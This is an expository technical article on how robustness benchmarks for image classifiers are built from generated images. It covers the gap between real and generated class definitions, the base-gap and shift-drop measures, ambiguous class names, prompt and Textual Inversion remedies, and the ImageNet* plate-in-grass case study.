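# Class mismatch in robustness benchmarks built from generated images

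## What a generated robustness benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture a label from a fixed list. Researchers train it on photographs that people have labelled and test it on other photographs of the same kind. A robustness benchmark tests whether the classifier still works when one thing about the pictures changes, such as the weather or the background. Many researchers now make these pictures with an image generator, which is cheap and flexible, but the generated objects can differ from those in the training photographs. If a researcher asks for a kettle in the snow and gets a kind of kettle that is rare in the training photographs, a wrong label is poor evidence that snow confuses the classifier, because the unusual kettle may have caused the error.

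The intended shift, which many papers call the "nuisance shift", is the change under test. A confounding shift is an unrequested change that accompanies it. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability.

Most of this work takes ImageNet as its source dataset, the collection of real images whose classes the benchmark should reproduce. ImageNet borrows its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms into entries called synsets, each with a definition and a parent category. The version researchers usually train on has 1,000 synsets, none of which is a subcategory of another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). It holds about 1.28 million training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and another 50 per class for validation. Some classes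 are broad and others are very narrow, including 120 dog breeds.

### Why researchers generate the test images

An ideal test of how well an ImageNet classifier recognizes dogs on a beach would use images of the same sorts of dogs as ImageNet, taken from the same angles and distances, with only the beach added. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) call such images counterfactual examples and compare ways of getting them.

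One way to build a robustness test set is to take new photographs. This gives strong control over what is in the picture, but it is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for an animal like a polar bear. ObjectNet is the best-known test set of this kind. Paid workers used a phone app to photograph objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, reports a fall in accuracy of about 40–45% relative to ImageNet. Because all three factors vary together, this figure doesn't show how much each contributes to the fall.

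Searching the web costs much less, but it works only if someone has already posted the right picture. When Vendrow and colleagues searched for unusual combinations of object and setting, the images they found often lacked one or the other.

A third option is to alter existing photographs by adding blur or artificial fog. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of such corruptions, does this. A major advantage here is that the dogs are still the ones in ImageNet's photographs. But the range of changes is narrow, and these corruptions can't, for example, move a dog to a beach.

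Rendering from 3D models offers the most exact control. The ImageNet part of *PUG* (2023) has 88,328 rendered images, with 64 backgrounds and varied size, texture, lighting and orientation. Its 724 3D models cover 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *MAPS*, by Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), covers 560 classes with 2,618 models and can vary nine properties of the camera, light and background independently. It still includes only 5 of the dog breeds (118 by their count), because good 3D models exist mostly for general categories and man-made things. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), a study of familiar objects in odd positions, researchers bought 3D models from several marketplaces and kept the best 30, but still expected a "reality gap" between render and photograph. Vendrow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that rendered images often fall short of photorealism, while Dünkel, Jesslen and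 colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, count realism among the strengths of rendering and see the supply of 3D models as the obstacle.

The remaining option is a text-to-image diffusion model, most often Stable Diffusion in this literature. Such a model is trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to remove noise from an image. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by a written prompt. Adding a new class or setting therefore takes only a few words, such as changing "a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a dog on a beach". Vendrow and colleagues used this method to build a benchmark of 23 shifts. Dünkel and colleagues added a control for the strength of each shift and published 192,168 images covering 14 shifts and 100 ImageNet classes. A camera or a rendering program could not easily produce weather of graded severity or images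 of a hundred classes at a time.

A prompt controls only the details it mentions. The image generator fills in the rest, such as a dog's breed, its size in the frame and its surroundings, based on its training data.

Generators also sometimes leave out the object entirely, producing a beach with no dog, for example. To filter out such images, researchers usually use CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a fitting caption are close together. The CLIP similarity between an image and the caption "a photo of a dog" measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, and researchers discard images that score too low. But the caption only names the class, so a picture of a dog scores well even if the source dataset doesn't contain that kind of dog.

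### The name of a class and its definition in practice

Besides its name, a class has a class definition, which consists of the subtypes, appearances and surroundings that occur in its images. This definition is usually written as p(X|c), the distribution of images X given the class c. For the class "kettle", one can think of it as a list of proportions, such as the share of images that show steel kettles, the share with a stove in view and the share taken from above.

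In ImageNet, those proportions depend on which pictures search engines returned and which ones workers accepted. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the collectors queried image search engines with WordNet synonyms. To get more pictures, the collectors added words from the parent category (for "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers then saw the WordNet definition, with a link to Wikipedia, and voted on whether each picture showed the thing defined. In a check across a sample of 80 synsets, 99.7% of the labels were correct, but nobody set out to make the proportions match those of the world.

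A diffusion model also has a p(X|c), learned from different pictures and captions. Dünkel and colleagues compare ImageNet's distribution with Stable Diffusion's, both conditional on the same c, and note that classifiers do markedly worse on Stable Diffusion's images. The mismatch is easy to overlook because the class name is the same in both. Vendrow and colleagues found it with plates, which usually hold food in ImageNet but were almost always empty in Stable Diffusion's images.

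The other methods also define their classes. In the rendered collection of Galella and colleagues, the median class has four 3D objects standing in for a class of roughly a thousand photographs. Anyone can look at those four objects and judge them, whereas the proportions inside a diffusion model can be seen only after generating many images.

### Base gap and shift drop

The standard safeguard is a second set of generated pictures, the base images, which show the class with no intended shift ("a photo of a kettle"). With these in hand there are three accuracies for one classifier: on real images from the source dataset, on base images, and on shifted images. The whole fall from the first to the last splits in two:

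real accuracy − shifted accuracy = (real accuracy − base accuracy) + (base accuracy − shifted accuracy)

The first bracket is the base gap and the second is the shift drop.

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 80% of real kettles, 50% of generated kettles, and 40% of generated kettles in snow. The base gap between real and generated kettles is 30 points, and the shift drop from adding snow is 10. Someone who compares only the first and last figures will attribute all 40 points to snow.

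Vendrow and colleagues call the shift drop, averaged over many classifiers, "absolute impact". Their CLIP filter removes more images under some shifts than under others, and a class may have no images left under a difficult shift. If the harder classes were missing from the snow images but not from the base images, snow would seem to lower accuracy less than it does. They therefore include only classes with at least five remaining images and compute base accuracy over those same classes.

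Dünkel and colleagues offer partial evidence on how much of a base gap comes from a different class definition. They generated 200 images for 100 ImageNet classes, once from the class names and once from words that Stable Diffusion had learned from ImageNet photographs by a method called Textual Inversion. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 68% on the first set and 74% on the second. The real photographs are the same in both comparisons, so the learned words reduced the base gap by six points. Better class definitions may not account for all six points, because a learned word can also pick up the general look of ImageNet photographs, such as their framing and light.

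Generated images have a distinctive look, whatever they depict. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, tried to hold content fixed by having a vision-language model caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then giving the captions to four current generators as prompts. A network could still tell the photographs from the generated copies with very high accuracy. Captions leave out a lot, so some differences in content surely remained, but they are unlikely to explain nearly perfect separation. *GenSyn10* (2026), which contains 60,000 small images from three recent open generators, likewise lists artifacts of the generators' architecture, along with learned biases and gaps in meaning.

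A difference that one network can detect may not make another network fail. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks on generated images alone, and found that error on generated images and error on real ones rose and fell together, with up to 92% of the variance shared for one of the generators. This is mildly reassuring, but those networks learned from generated images, whereas robustness benchmarks use such images to test networks that learned from photographs. It is safest to assume that a base gap reflects both class definition and the look of generated images, and that the gap alone does not show how much each contributes.

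A small base gap can also mislead. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes. Classifiers trained on real images were increasingly accurate on newer generators' images, which suggests that base gaps are shrinking. But classifiers trained on newer generators' images did worse on real ones. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached 73.0% on real test images. One trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, made from class names, reached 45.5%, and one trained on images from the 2025 model Qwen-Image reached 9.9%. The decline is partly due to poor texture and fine detail. In addition, many of the newer models, given only a class name, produce a narrow range of typical pictures that misses much of the variety in the real class. If a generator draws only easy kettles, the base gap can be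 zero or even negative while the two class definitions differ greatly, and the benchmark then tests the effect of snow only on easy kettles.

### Two ways the subtraction fails

The benchmark is meant to show how far accuracy would fall if the kettles in the source dataset were pictured in snow. People build it because no one has those pictures. The shift drop is a substitute, measured by comparing accuracy on generated kettles with and without snow. It gives the right answer only if snow lowers accuracy as much for generated kettles as it would for the source dataset's kettles.

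An example shows how loose this can be. Suppose all the kettles in the source dataset are steel, but the generator draws half its kettles in steel and half in white plastic. The classifier gets 80% of the steel kettles right and 20% of the white ones, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Each row below shows a different possible effect of snow, and all the numbers are invented.

| Effect of snow | Steel kettles | White kettles | All generated kettles | Shift drop | True cost for the source class |
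|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms white kettles only | 80% → 80% | 20% → 0% | 50% → 40% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Takes a fifth of the correct answers from each | 80% → 64% | 20% → 16% | 50% → 40% | 10 points | 16 points |
| Harms steel kettles only | 80% → 60% | 20% → 20% | 50% → 40% | 10 points | 20 points |

The benchmark's three figures (80, 50 and 40) are identical in every row, but the true drop due to snow ranges from zero to twice the shift drop. More images of the same sort would not narrow this range. Someone would have to sort the generated kettles by type and score each type separately, or change the generator so that it draws the right types.

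The table is also based on the assumption that half of the kettles in the snow are still steel. The words "in the snow" might make the generator produce more camping kettles, or more kettles far off in a landscape. That would be a confounding shift absent from the base images, and the shift drop would include its whole effect. Dünkel and colleagues concede something similar about their own benchmark, writing that failures "cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept".

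The subtraction also fails when base accuracy is very low, because the shift drop can never exceed base accuracy. If a classifier gets 4% of the generated kettles right without snow and 1% with it, the shift drop is 3 points. This benchmark would rank snow among the mildest shifts even if snow took the same classifier from 80% to 20% on real kettles. Averaging over classes hides the problem. If six of ten classes lose 20 points each and the other four start and stay at zero, the average shift drop is 12 points, and a reader cannot tell from that average that four of the classes were never tested.

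Dividing the shift drop by base accuracy is an unreliable fix when base accuracy is low. With 50 images per class, a base accuracy of 4% means only two images were classified correctly. Dünkel and colleagues use a different ratio for their summary scores. They add up how much a classifier's error rises above its unshifted level at each shift strength, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a much older network. This puts easy and hard shifts on a common scale. A class on which both networks already fail without the shift adds nothing to either sum, so this score doesn't show the failure either.

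## How images generated from a class name depart from the original class

Much of what researchers know about the images generators produce from ImageNet's class names comes from attempts to replace ImageNet entirely. These attempts use a generator such as Stable Diffusion to rebuild the dataset from its list of names, so that nobody would need to collect photographs to train a classifier. A robustness benchmark's base images are generated in the same way, but in much smaller numbers, so the faults in the rebuilt classes show what can go wrong before anyone adds an effect such as snow.

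In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to rebuild ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with 126,689 photographs. They generated as many images for each class as the original dataset has, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. Their simplest prompt was the class name alone, or several names separated by commas if the synset has synonyms. The network trained on images from this prompt reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for one trained on the photographs.

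*Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) rebuilt all 1,000 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the full text of each synset as the prompt and generating 1,200 training images and 50 test images per class. On real photographs, a ResNet-RS-152 scored 80.8% when trained on ImageNet and 23.0% when trained on the generated copy.

### Five kinds of departure

Some generated images show the wrong sense of the class name. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion generated butterflies for "papillon", which is French for butterfly but in ImageNet is a breed of toy spaniel. They also found that the images for "wing" were wrong, and that those for "walking stick", "green mamba" and "iron" were partly wrong. "Walking stick" is an insect in ImageNet, but some of the images showed canes, and some images for the snake "green mamba" showed a car of that name. Marwood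 and colleagues got pictures of the performer Drake for "drake", the male duck. All of these are out-of-class images, meaning that they do not show the class they are labelled with.

Generated images can also show the wrong subtype. ImageNet's whiskey jugs are clay jars with distinctive labels, but people use the name for other jugs too, and Stable Diffusion also generates those, so an image can match the name without matching the class. In ImageNet's photographs of fiddler crabs, the male's one enormous claw is prominent. Stable Diffusion mostly produced recognizable crabs without that emphasis, in more shapes and colours than a single species would have. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw the same problem in many other animals and fungi, though less in dog breeds, perhaps because the internet has so many pictures of dogs.

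The surroundings can also differ. *DataDream* (Kim, Bader and colleagues, 2024) examines the Spitfire class in a dataset of aircraft photographs. The dataset tends to show its planes on the ground, in a hangar or taking off, while two earlier generation methods put them in scenes that the dataset is unlikely to contain. This complicates a benchmark about backgrounds, because its base images already have a background shift.

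Differences in style are often obvious. Many of the "pirate ship" images were illustrations. Marwood and colleagues found that, at the generator's default settings, even images that look like photographs are well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed, unlike most ImageNet pictures.

Finally, the generated images vary less than ImageNet's. They tend to show one large, centred object, whereas ImageNet images have many more settings and sometimes show several objects of the class. For "quail", Marwood and colleagues repeatedly got much the same bird.

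### Why ambiguous words cause trouble

Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, which turns each word into a vector that also depends on the words around it. The network that removes the noise uses these vectors at every step. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses. A program translating "bat" into French from such a vector still has to choose between the word for the animal and the word for the baseball bat. A diffusion model doesn't have to choose, so both senses influence the removal of noise and can end up in the picture. Rassin and colleagues had already seen this in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and less often in Stable Diffusion, and called it "homonym duplication".

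White and Cotterell tested the two halves of their explanation separately. In the first test, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated 30 images from each average. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. These figures cover only pairs that had been seen to combine, so the typical rate of both appearing may be lower. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead.

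They then wrote sets of similar sentences in which a word was either ambiguous or leaned towards one sense, and estimated a direction for each sense from the differences between the encodings. When they removed one sense from a prompt's encoding and added the other, the images moved towards the added sense. This is good evidence that the senses are at least partly separable inside the encoding, although they tested six hand-picked words, including "crane", "seal" and "bass".

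The other words in a prompt also affect which sense of a class name is depicted. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), the prompt "a photo of a bat" produced images of the animal, while "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced images of a baseball bat. The words that a benchmark adds to create its intended shift could therefore also change the sense of the class name, which would be a confounding shift.

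An extra noun in the prompt can distort the image even when the class name has only one sense. The prompt "a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. Du and colleagues' explanation is that the rough outline of an image forms first, so if two things have similar outlines, the details of one can fill in the shape of the other. They found these cases with a program that searches for prompts that make the generator fail, so their examples show that such errors can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Research on ambiguity continued in 2025, when *Un-Doubling Diffusion* proposed using a language model to deal with homonym duplication.

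### What a better prompt can repair

One remedy is to add the class's WordNet parent or definition to the prompt. For "papillon", the parent is "toy spaniel" and the definition describes a small, slender toy spaniel with erect ears. With either addition, Stable Diffusion generated images of the dog.

Sariyildiz and colleagues measured the effect of these additions at two values of the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step the network predicts the noise to remove twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

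combined prediction = prediction without prompt + γ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1, the combined prediction equals the prediction made with the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, so the pictures fit the prompt more clearly but look more alike. The table shows how accurately networks trained on each version of ImageNet-100 classify real photographs.

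| Prompt | Guidance 7.5 | Guidance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 63.5% |
| Class name and parent | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Class name and definition | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| Class name and parent, inside a random scene | 51.5% | 63.1% |

At the default setting, the definition added 4.8 points. Only two of the 100 classes were wholly wrong, and correcting them could directly add at most two points, so the definition must have helped in other ways too. The researchers noticed slightly more varied poses and viewpoints, and more natural-looking pirate ships. Lowering the guidance scale helped far more than any wording did, adding 20.4 points for the plain class name. After that, the WordNet text could improve little. The missing variety evidently hurt this classifier more than the wrong senses did.

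Clarifying an ambiguous prompt can raise a class's accuracy far more than an average over many classes suggests. Marwood and colleagues generated 50 images for each class, classified them with a network trained on ImageNet, and reviewed by hand the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy. They judged ambiguity to be the only cause of the low accuracy in 105 of these, and reworded those prompts as little as possible. The network's accuracy on the whole generated set rose from 68.5% to 72.2%. Since the images for the other 895 classes stayed the same, the reworded classes must have gained about 35 points on average. The rewording reduced the base gap from 12.3 points to 8.6, so ambiguous names accounted for nearly a third of the original gap.

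Adding WordNet text to a prompt can also introduce mistakes. The parent of "shih-tzu" is "toy dog", and adding it produced many dog-shaped toys. Adding "shed", the parent of "boathouse", produced sheds that were not in the water. Even the phrase "a photo of", which is common in benchmark prompts, lowered accuracy by about five points in one of the group's smaller tests. Someone still has to check the images after changing a prompt.

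Some evidence suggests that adding definitions to the prompts also changes the style of the images. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet classes. At low guidance, the network trained on class-name images classified 41.8% of the drawings correctly, compared with 39.1% for the network trained on photographs. With definitions in the prompts, the figure fell to 33.8%, probably because the generated images included fewer drawings for the network to learn from.

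WordNet definitions can't correct other departures. ImageNet's collectors happened to gather photographs of labelled clay jars for the class "whiskey jug", and a definition of the term can't convey that. A person who studied the photographs could describe the jars in a prompt, but would have to do the same for every class, and the generator might ignore the description. When Marwood and colleagues asked for quails of various sizes, ages and degrees of oddity, they got only a little more variety than with "quail" alone.

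### Lost diversity and a shifted centre

A generated class can differ from the original in two ways, which call for different remedies. It can lose diversity, as when a generator asked for kettles draws only the most ordinary kettle, though its average kettle may still be right. The centre of the class can also be in the wrong place, as when the generator draws teapots of every kind instead.

Marwood and colleagues measured the shift and spread of classes using CLIP's image vectors. The centre of a class is the average of its images' vectors, scaled to length one. A shift is the distance between two centres, and the spread is the average squared distance of a class's images from its centre, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. They compared four generated versions of ImageNet. In the fourth, each image had its own prompt, made by adding random words about appearance, size, position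 and photographic style.

| Generated set | ImageNet-trained network, tested on generated images | Network trained on generated images, tested on ImageNet | Spread, as a share of ImageNet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original synset text, guidance 7.5 | 68.5% | 23.0% | not given |
| 105 prompts reworded, guidance 7.5 | 72.2% | 26.3% | 41% |
| Same prompts, guidance 2.5 | 59.2% | 43.4% | 69% |
| A different prompt for every image | 50.9% | 45.3% | 84% |

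As the spread approaches ImageNet's, the generated images become better training material but harder for the ImageNet-trained network, and the base gap grows from 8.6 to 29.9 points. A benchmark designer who wanted a small base gap would therefore pick the settings in the second row, where the classes have less than half of ImageNet's spread. Low guidance also makes the images less coherent, which probably explains some of the growth in the gap.

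To find out how much each fault matters, the researchers took images generated at guidance 2.5 and gave each one the label of the nearest class centre. When they used the centres of the generated classes themselves, 82.0% of the labels were correct. The other 18.0% of images are so scattered that they lie closer to another class, an error the researchers attribute to diversity. Although the generated classes are narrower than ImageNet's overall, some of their images still fall outside their class. When the researchers replaced each centre with the vector of the class's text prompt, accuracy fell to 74.9%. They attribute the extra 7.1 points of error to a shifted centre and conclude that diversity is the larger problem.

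That conclusion depends on measuring the shift from the text prompt. A benchmark is supposed to match the photographs, and a table in the study's appendix also compares the generated images with those. Only 66.0% of the same generated images get the right label when they are compared with the centres of ImageNet's real classes. By that measure, the shift lowers accuracy by 16 points, nearly as much as the scatter does. Some of that drop may come from the look of generated images, since CLIP's vectors can reflect style as well as content.

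Stable Diffusion's "hammer" images were mostly incoherent objects, while its "nail" images were realistic pictures of screws, nuts and bolts. The researchers used CLIP to label each image with the nearest text prompt. The label matched the class name for 14% of real hammer photographs and 16% of generated ones, against averages of 70.1% and 74.9% over all classes. CLIP's text vector for "hammer" is evidently a poor match for hammers, so it gave the generator little usable information about them. For "nail", the label matched for 58% of real photographs and 84% of generated images. The generator had followed CLIP's vector closely but produced the wrong objects, so a filter based on CLIP similarity would probably keep most of these images.

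A prompt that changes the setting can affect both the spread and the centre of a class. Marwood and colleagues generated 1,200 images for each of four school bus prompts and labelled each image by the nearest centre among their generated classes. The labels were correct for 92.5% of the images from "school bus", 96.2% from "yellow school bus", 90.7% from "purple school bus" and 88.2% from "purple school bus in a jungle". Adding "yellow" also halved the spread. The jungle prompt is much like one from a robustness benchmark. The researchers say it moves the centre of the class further away and limits the range of backgrounds.

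### Adapting the generator with real photographs

Photographs may capture a class that words can't describe well enough. Textual Inversion uses photographs to learn new words, called class tokens, without changing the generator. In DataDream, Kim and colleagues changed the generator itself by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reproduce 16 real photographs per class from the prompt "a photo of a [class name]". To keep the training small, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. One version of DataDream learns a separate correction for each class, and another learns a single correction for the whole dataset.

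DataDream's adapted model fixed the clearest errors. ImageNet's "iron" is the appliance for pressing clothes, but the earlier images by Sariyildiz and colleagues mostly showed the metal or things made of it. DataDream's images showed the appliance. They also showed the DHC-3-800 aircraft with its propeller, which another method had left out.

To measure the benefit, Kim and colleagues generated 500 images per class for ten datasets and used them to fine-tune CLIP as a classifier. On the aircraft dataset, CLIP scored 23.8% without fine-tuning. Images from the better of two earlier methods, both of which also use real photographs, raised the score to 34.5%, and DataDream's images raised it to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on the 16 photographs per class alone gave 59.3%. On ImageNet the gain from DataDream's images was much smaller, from 70.2% to 71.6%, and the 16 photographs alone did better, at 73.4%.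 CLIP already recognizes most ImageNet classes, so this test leaves little room for better images to raise the score.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with the photographs more directly. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features that a network extracts from each set of images, then measures how much the two distributions differ in position and shape, so it detects a shifted centre as well as lost diversity. DataDream's distances, calculated for each ImageNet class, were generally lower than those of the earlier methods.

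Adaptation also copies incidental features of the example images. The generated Spitfires appeared in the dataset's usual settings and colours, with the same black border along the bottom of the picture. When the only example was a monochrome photograph, the version with a separate correction for each class produced only black-and-white images. This imitation is mostly welcome in base images, but it could be a hindrance when a benchmark needs a Spitfire in an unusual place. The study doesn't test this, because it generated every image with the same plain prompt it had used for training.

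### Newer generators

All of these results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. Two later studies compared them with newer generators by measuring how well the generated images work as training data. Neither study counted wrong senses or wrong subtypes, so they can't show whether a 2025 model still draws butterflies for "papillon". In one of them, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), researchers used each of several models to generate 130,000 images of the ImageNet-100 classes from the class names alone. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 59.2% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for the larger XL version. The researchers suspect that the newer models produce less varied images.

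Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same decline in the thirteen generators they tested and used two measures to look for the cause. Both measures use CLIP's vector space, where each real image has a neighbourhood of similar images. Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. High density with low coverage means that the generator mostly produces a few typical pictures. Low values of both mean that the generated images have moved away from the real ones. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density, which suggests lost diversity. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and a 2024 model called Sana were low on both, which suggests that the centre of their image distribution had shifted.

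Longer prompts help newer models considerably. The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the objects, foreground and background. They put the class name before each description. Coverage and accuracy on real images both rose, and coverage rose most for the models that had done worst with class names. Such captions can include subtypes and surroundings that a class name leaves out. Writing them requires the original photographs. The researchers consider this requirement impractical for generating training data, but anyone building a benchmark from ImageNet already has the photographs.

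The captions did little to restore texture and fine detail, some of which is lost regardless of the prompt. These generators work on a compressed form of the image and expand it at the end. When the researchers compressed and expanded real photographs in the same way, without generating anything, a network trained on the results dropped in accuracy on unaltered photographs from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. The compressor from Flux, a 2024 model, did no better than the one from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

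## Did the grass cause the failure? ImageNet* and the plates

Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified only 2% of them correctly. The pictures differed from the training photographs in at least two ways, and either could explain the errors. The plates were in grass, and nearly all of them were empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food.

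To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed pictures of plates like ImageNet's, with food on them, in the grass. They used Textual Inversion to learn a class token from ImageNet's photographs of plates, then replaced "plate" in the prompt with that token. They also learned tokens for the other 999 classes. The result is ImageNet*, a tool that takes an ImageNet class and a requested change and returns matching images. Vendrow and colleagues presented it in 2023 at a workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference.

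### Plates with and without food

On images generated with the class token, ResNet-50 scored 90% for plates with no intended shift and 75% for plates in the grass. The researchers then used the token to generate empty plates, without asking for grass, and accuracy fell to 6%.

| | No grass requested | In the grass |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's kind of plate, usually with food | 90% (class token) | 75% (class token) |
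| Empty plate | 6% (class token) | 2% (class name) |

The classifier scored 90% on plates with food and no grass. Stable Diffusion generated these plates too, so the look of its pictures does not explain the classifier's failure on ImageNet*. Adding grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, to 75%, so grass does limited harm to the kind of plate the classifier learned from. Removing the food instead lowered accuracy by 84 points, to 6%, so an empty plate is enough to cause an almost total failure even without grass.

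If empty plates score only 6% without grass, images made from the class name could never have shown what grass does. Base images would at least have given a warning. In further examples with plates and theatre stages, the researchers found that accuracy on class-name images was low whatever shift they asked for. Anyone who compared such images with and without grass would have seen a very large base gap and almost no shift drop. They would have had no reason to blame the grass, but they still would not have known that the missing food was the problem.

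Vendrow and colleagues do not report how many images each percentage is based on. If there were 100 for each, the margin of error on the 15-point drop would be about 10 points either way, and the difference between 6% and 2% could easily be chance. The 84-point fall would be too large to attribute to chance even with far fewer images.

Even the 15 points may not be due to grass. Suppose adding "in the grass" to the prompt made Stable Diffusion leave the food off some of the plates. If full plates score 90% with or without grass and empty ones score 6%, accuracy falls to 75% when about 18% of the plates are empty. The grass itself would then have no effect. Checking this would require counting the plates with food in both sets of images.

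The 6% result shows that an empty plate is enough to cause the failure, but the class-name plates may also have had other faults, such as an unusual shape or camera angle. Using the class name to request a plate of food in the grass would test this. If accuracy rose to about 75%, the missing food would explain nearly all of the failure. If it stayed low, the class-name plates must differ from ImageNet's in some other important way.

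The researchers also used the class token to generate plates with blueberries, and accuracy again fell far below that on the base images. Those plates were not empty, so "emptiness" doesn't seem quite the right description, and the classifier may depend on something more like a served meal. WordNet lists "a main course served on a plate" as one sense of "plate", which raises the question of whether an empty plate belongs in the class at all.

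The plate is also an extreme case, as the researchers themselves say. The average gain from learned words in Dünkel and colleagues' test was only six points, so a class name can ruin the test for one class while changing a benchmark's overall score modestly.

### Photographs of real plates

All of these figures come from generated images, and asking Stable Diffusion for an empty plate could change more than the food. It might, for instance, draw empty plates in the style of a shop catalogue. The researchers therefore photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the same ResNet-50 on the photographs. They present the predictions as further confirmation that the missing food, rather than the grass, caused the failure.

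Photographs of all four combinations show the effect of removing the food both on the table and in the grass, and the effect of the grass with both a full plate and an empty one. With only a full plate on a table and an empty plate in the grass, food and grass would have changed together, as they did in the original test.

A handful of photographs is still weak statistical evidence. Suppose the classifier saw one photograph of each combination and got two of the four right. There are six ways to pick two photographs out of four, so even if food made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the two it got right were the two with food. With two photographs of each combination and four correct answers, that chance would be one in 70. But photographs of the same plate and the same meal are not independent, so additional ones would add less evidence than this suggests.

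One photograph of a real empty plate that gets a wrong label is enough to show that the failure also happens outside generated images, but not how often real empty plates get wrong labels. The generated images give a rate, but only for plates generated by Stable Diffusion. The argument that the food explains the failure is convincing because both kinds of evidence support it and the difference in the generated images is so large.

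### How Textual Inversion learns a class token

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion so that people could ask an image generator for pictures of a particular thing, such as their own cat or a favourite toy. The generator's text encoder first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word in the prompt. Textual Inversion adds one new word to the lookup table and searches for the embedding that makes the generator best at reproducing example pictures of the thing, while the rest of the generator stays frozen.

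Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The program picks an example picture and puts the new word in a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a" followed by the word.
2. It compresses the picture into the form the generator works on and adds random noise.
3. The frozen generator, guided by the prompt, predicts what noise the program added.
4. The program measures the error in this prediction and adjusts the new word's embedding slightly to reduce it.

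In symbols, the search looks for the embedding v that minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the compressed picture with noise at level t, c(v) is the encoded prompt containing the new word, and ε_θ is the generator's prediction of the noise. The generator's developers trained it with the same denoising loss, but now only v can change.

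Gal and colleagues typically used three to five pictures of a single object and 5,000 steps, which took about two hours per object. For ImageNet*, Vendrow and colleagues used the training photographs of a whole class and 3,000 steps for each of the 1,000 classes.

The search also needs a starting point. Gal and colleagues started from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat". In the code that Vendrow and colleagues published, the user supplies the name of the class. They also learned tokens for datasets of aircraft and pets, starting every class from "airplane" or "pet" because a name like "E-170" could be misleading.

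Because the generator is frozen, it keeps everything it has learned about grass, snow and night. This is a major advantage for a benchmark that has to put the class in new settings. DreamBooth, the main alternative at the time, retrains the entire generator on the example pictures. This can make it fit the examples more closely but may damage its ability to draw other things.

One could also describe the objects in ordinary words. Gal and colleagues tested this by asking paid workers to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30. Pictures made from these descriptions looked less like the object than pictures made with the learned word, and they followed the rest of the prompt less closely. The researchers suspect that the generator uses only part of a long description and may leave out the requested setting. If so, describing a whiskey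 jug carefully in a benchmark prompt could make it harder to generate a picture of the jug in snow.

### What a single word can hold

A class is much more varied than one cat, and it isn't obvious that a single embedding can represent all of it. Gal and colleagues found that the generator's pictures for the word "doctor" showed little variety in gender and ethnicity, so they learned a replacement word from a small, more diverse set of pictures, and it produced more varied doctors. This shows that a learned word can widen a class, but not that it reproduces the right proportions. For example, if 90% of ImageNet's plates hold food, the share could differ among plates generated from a learned word.

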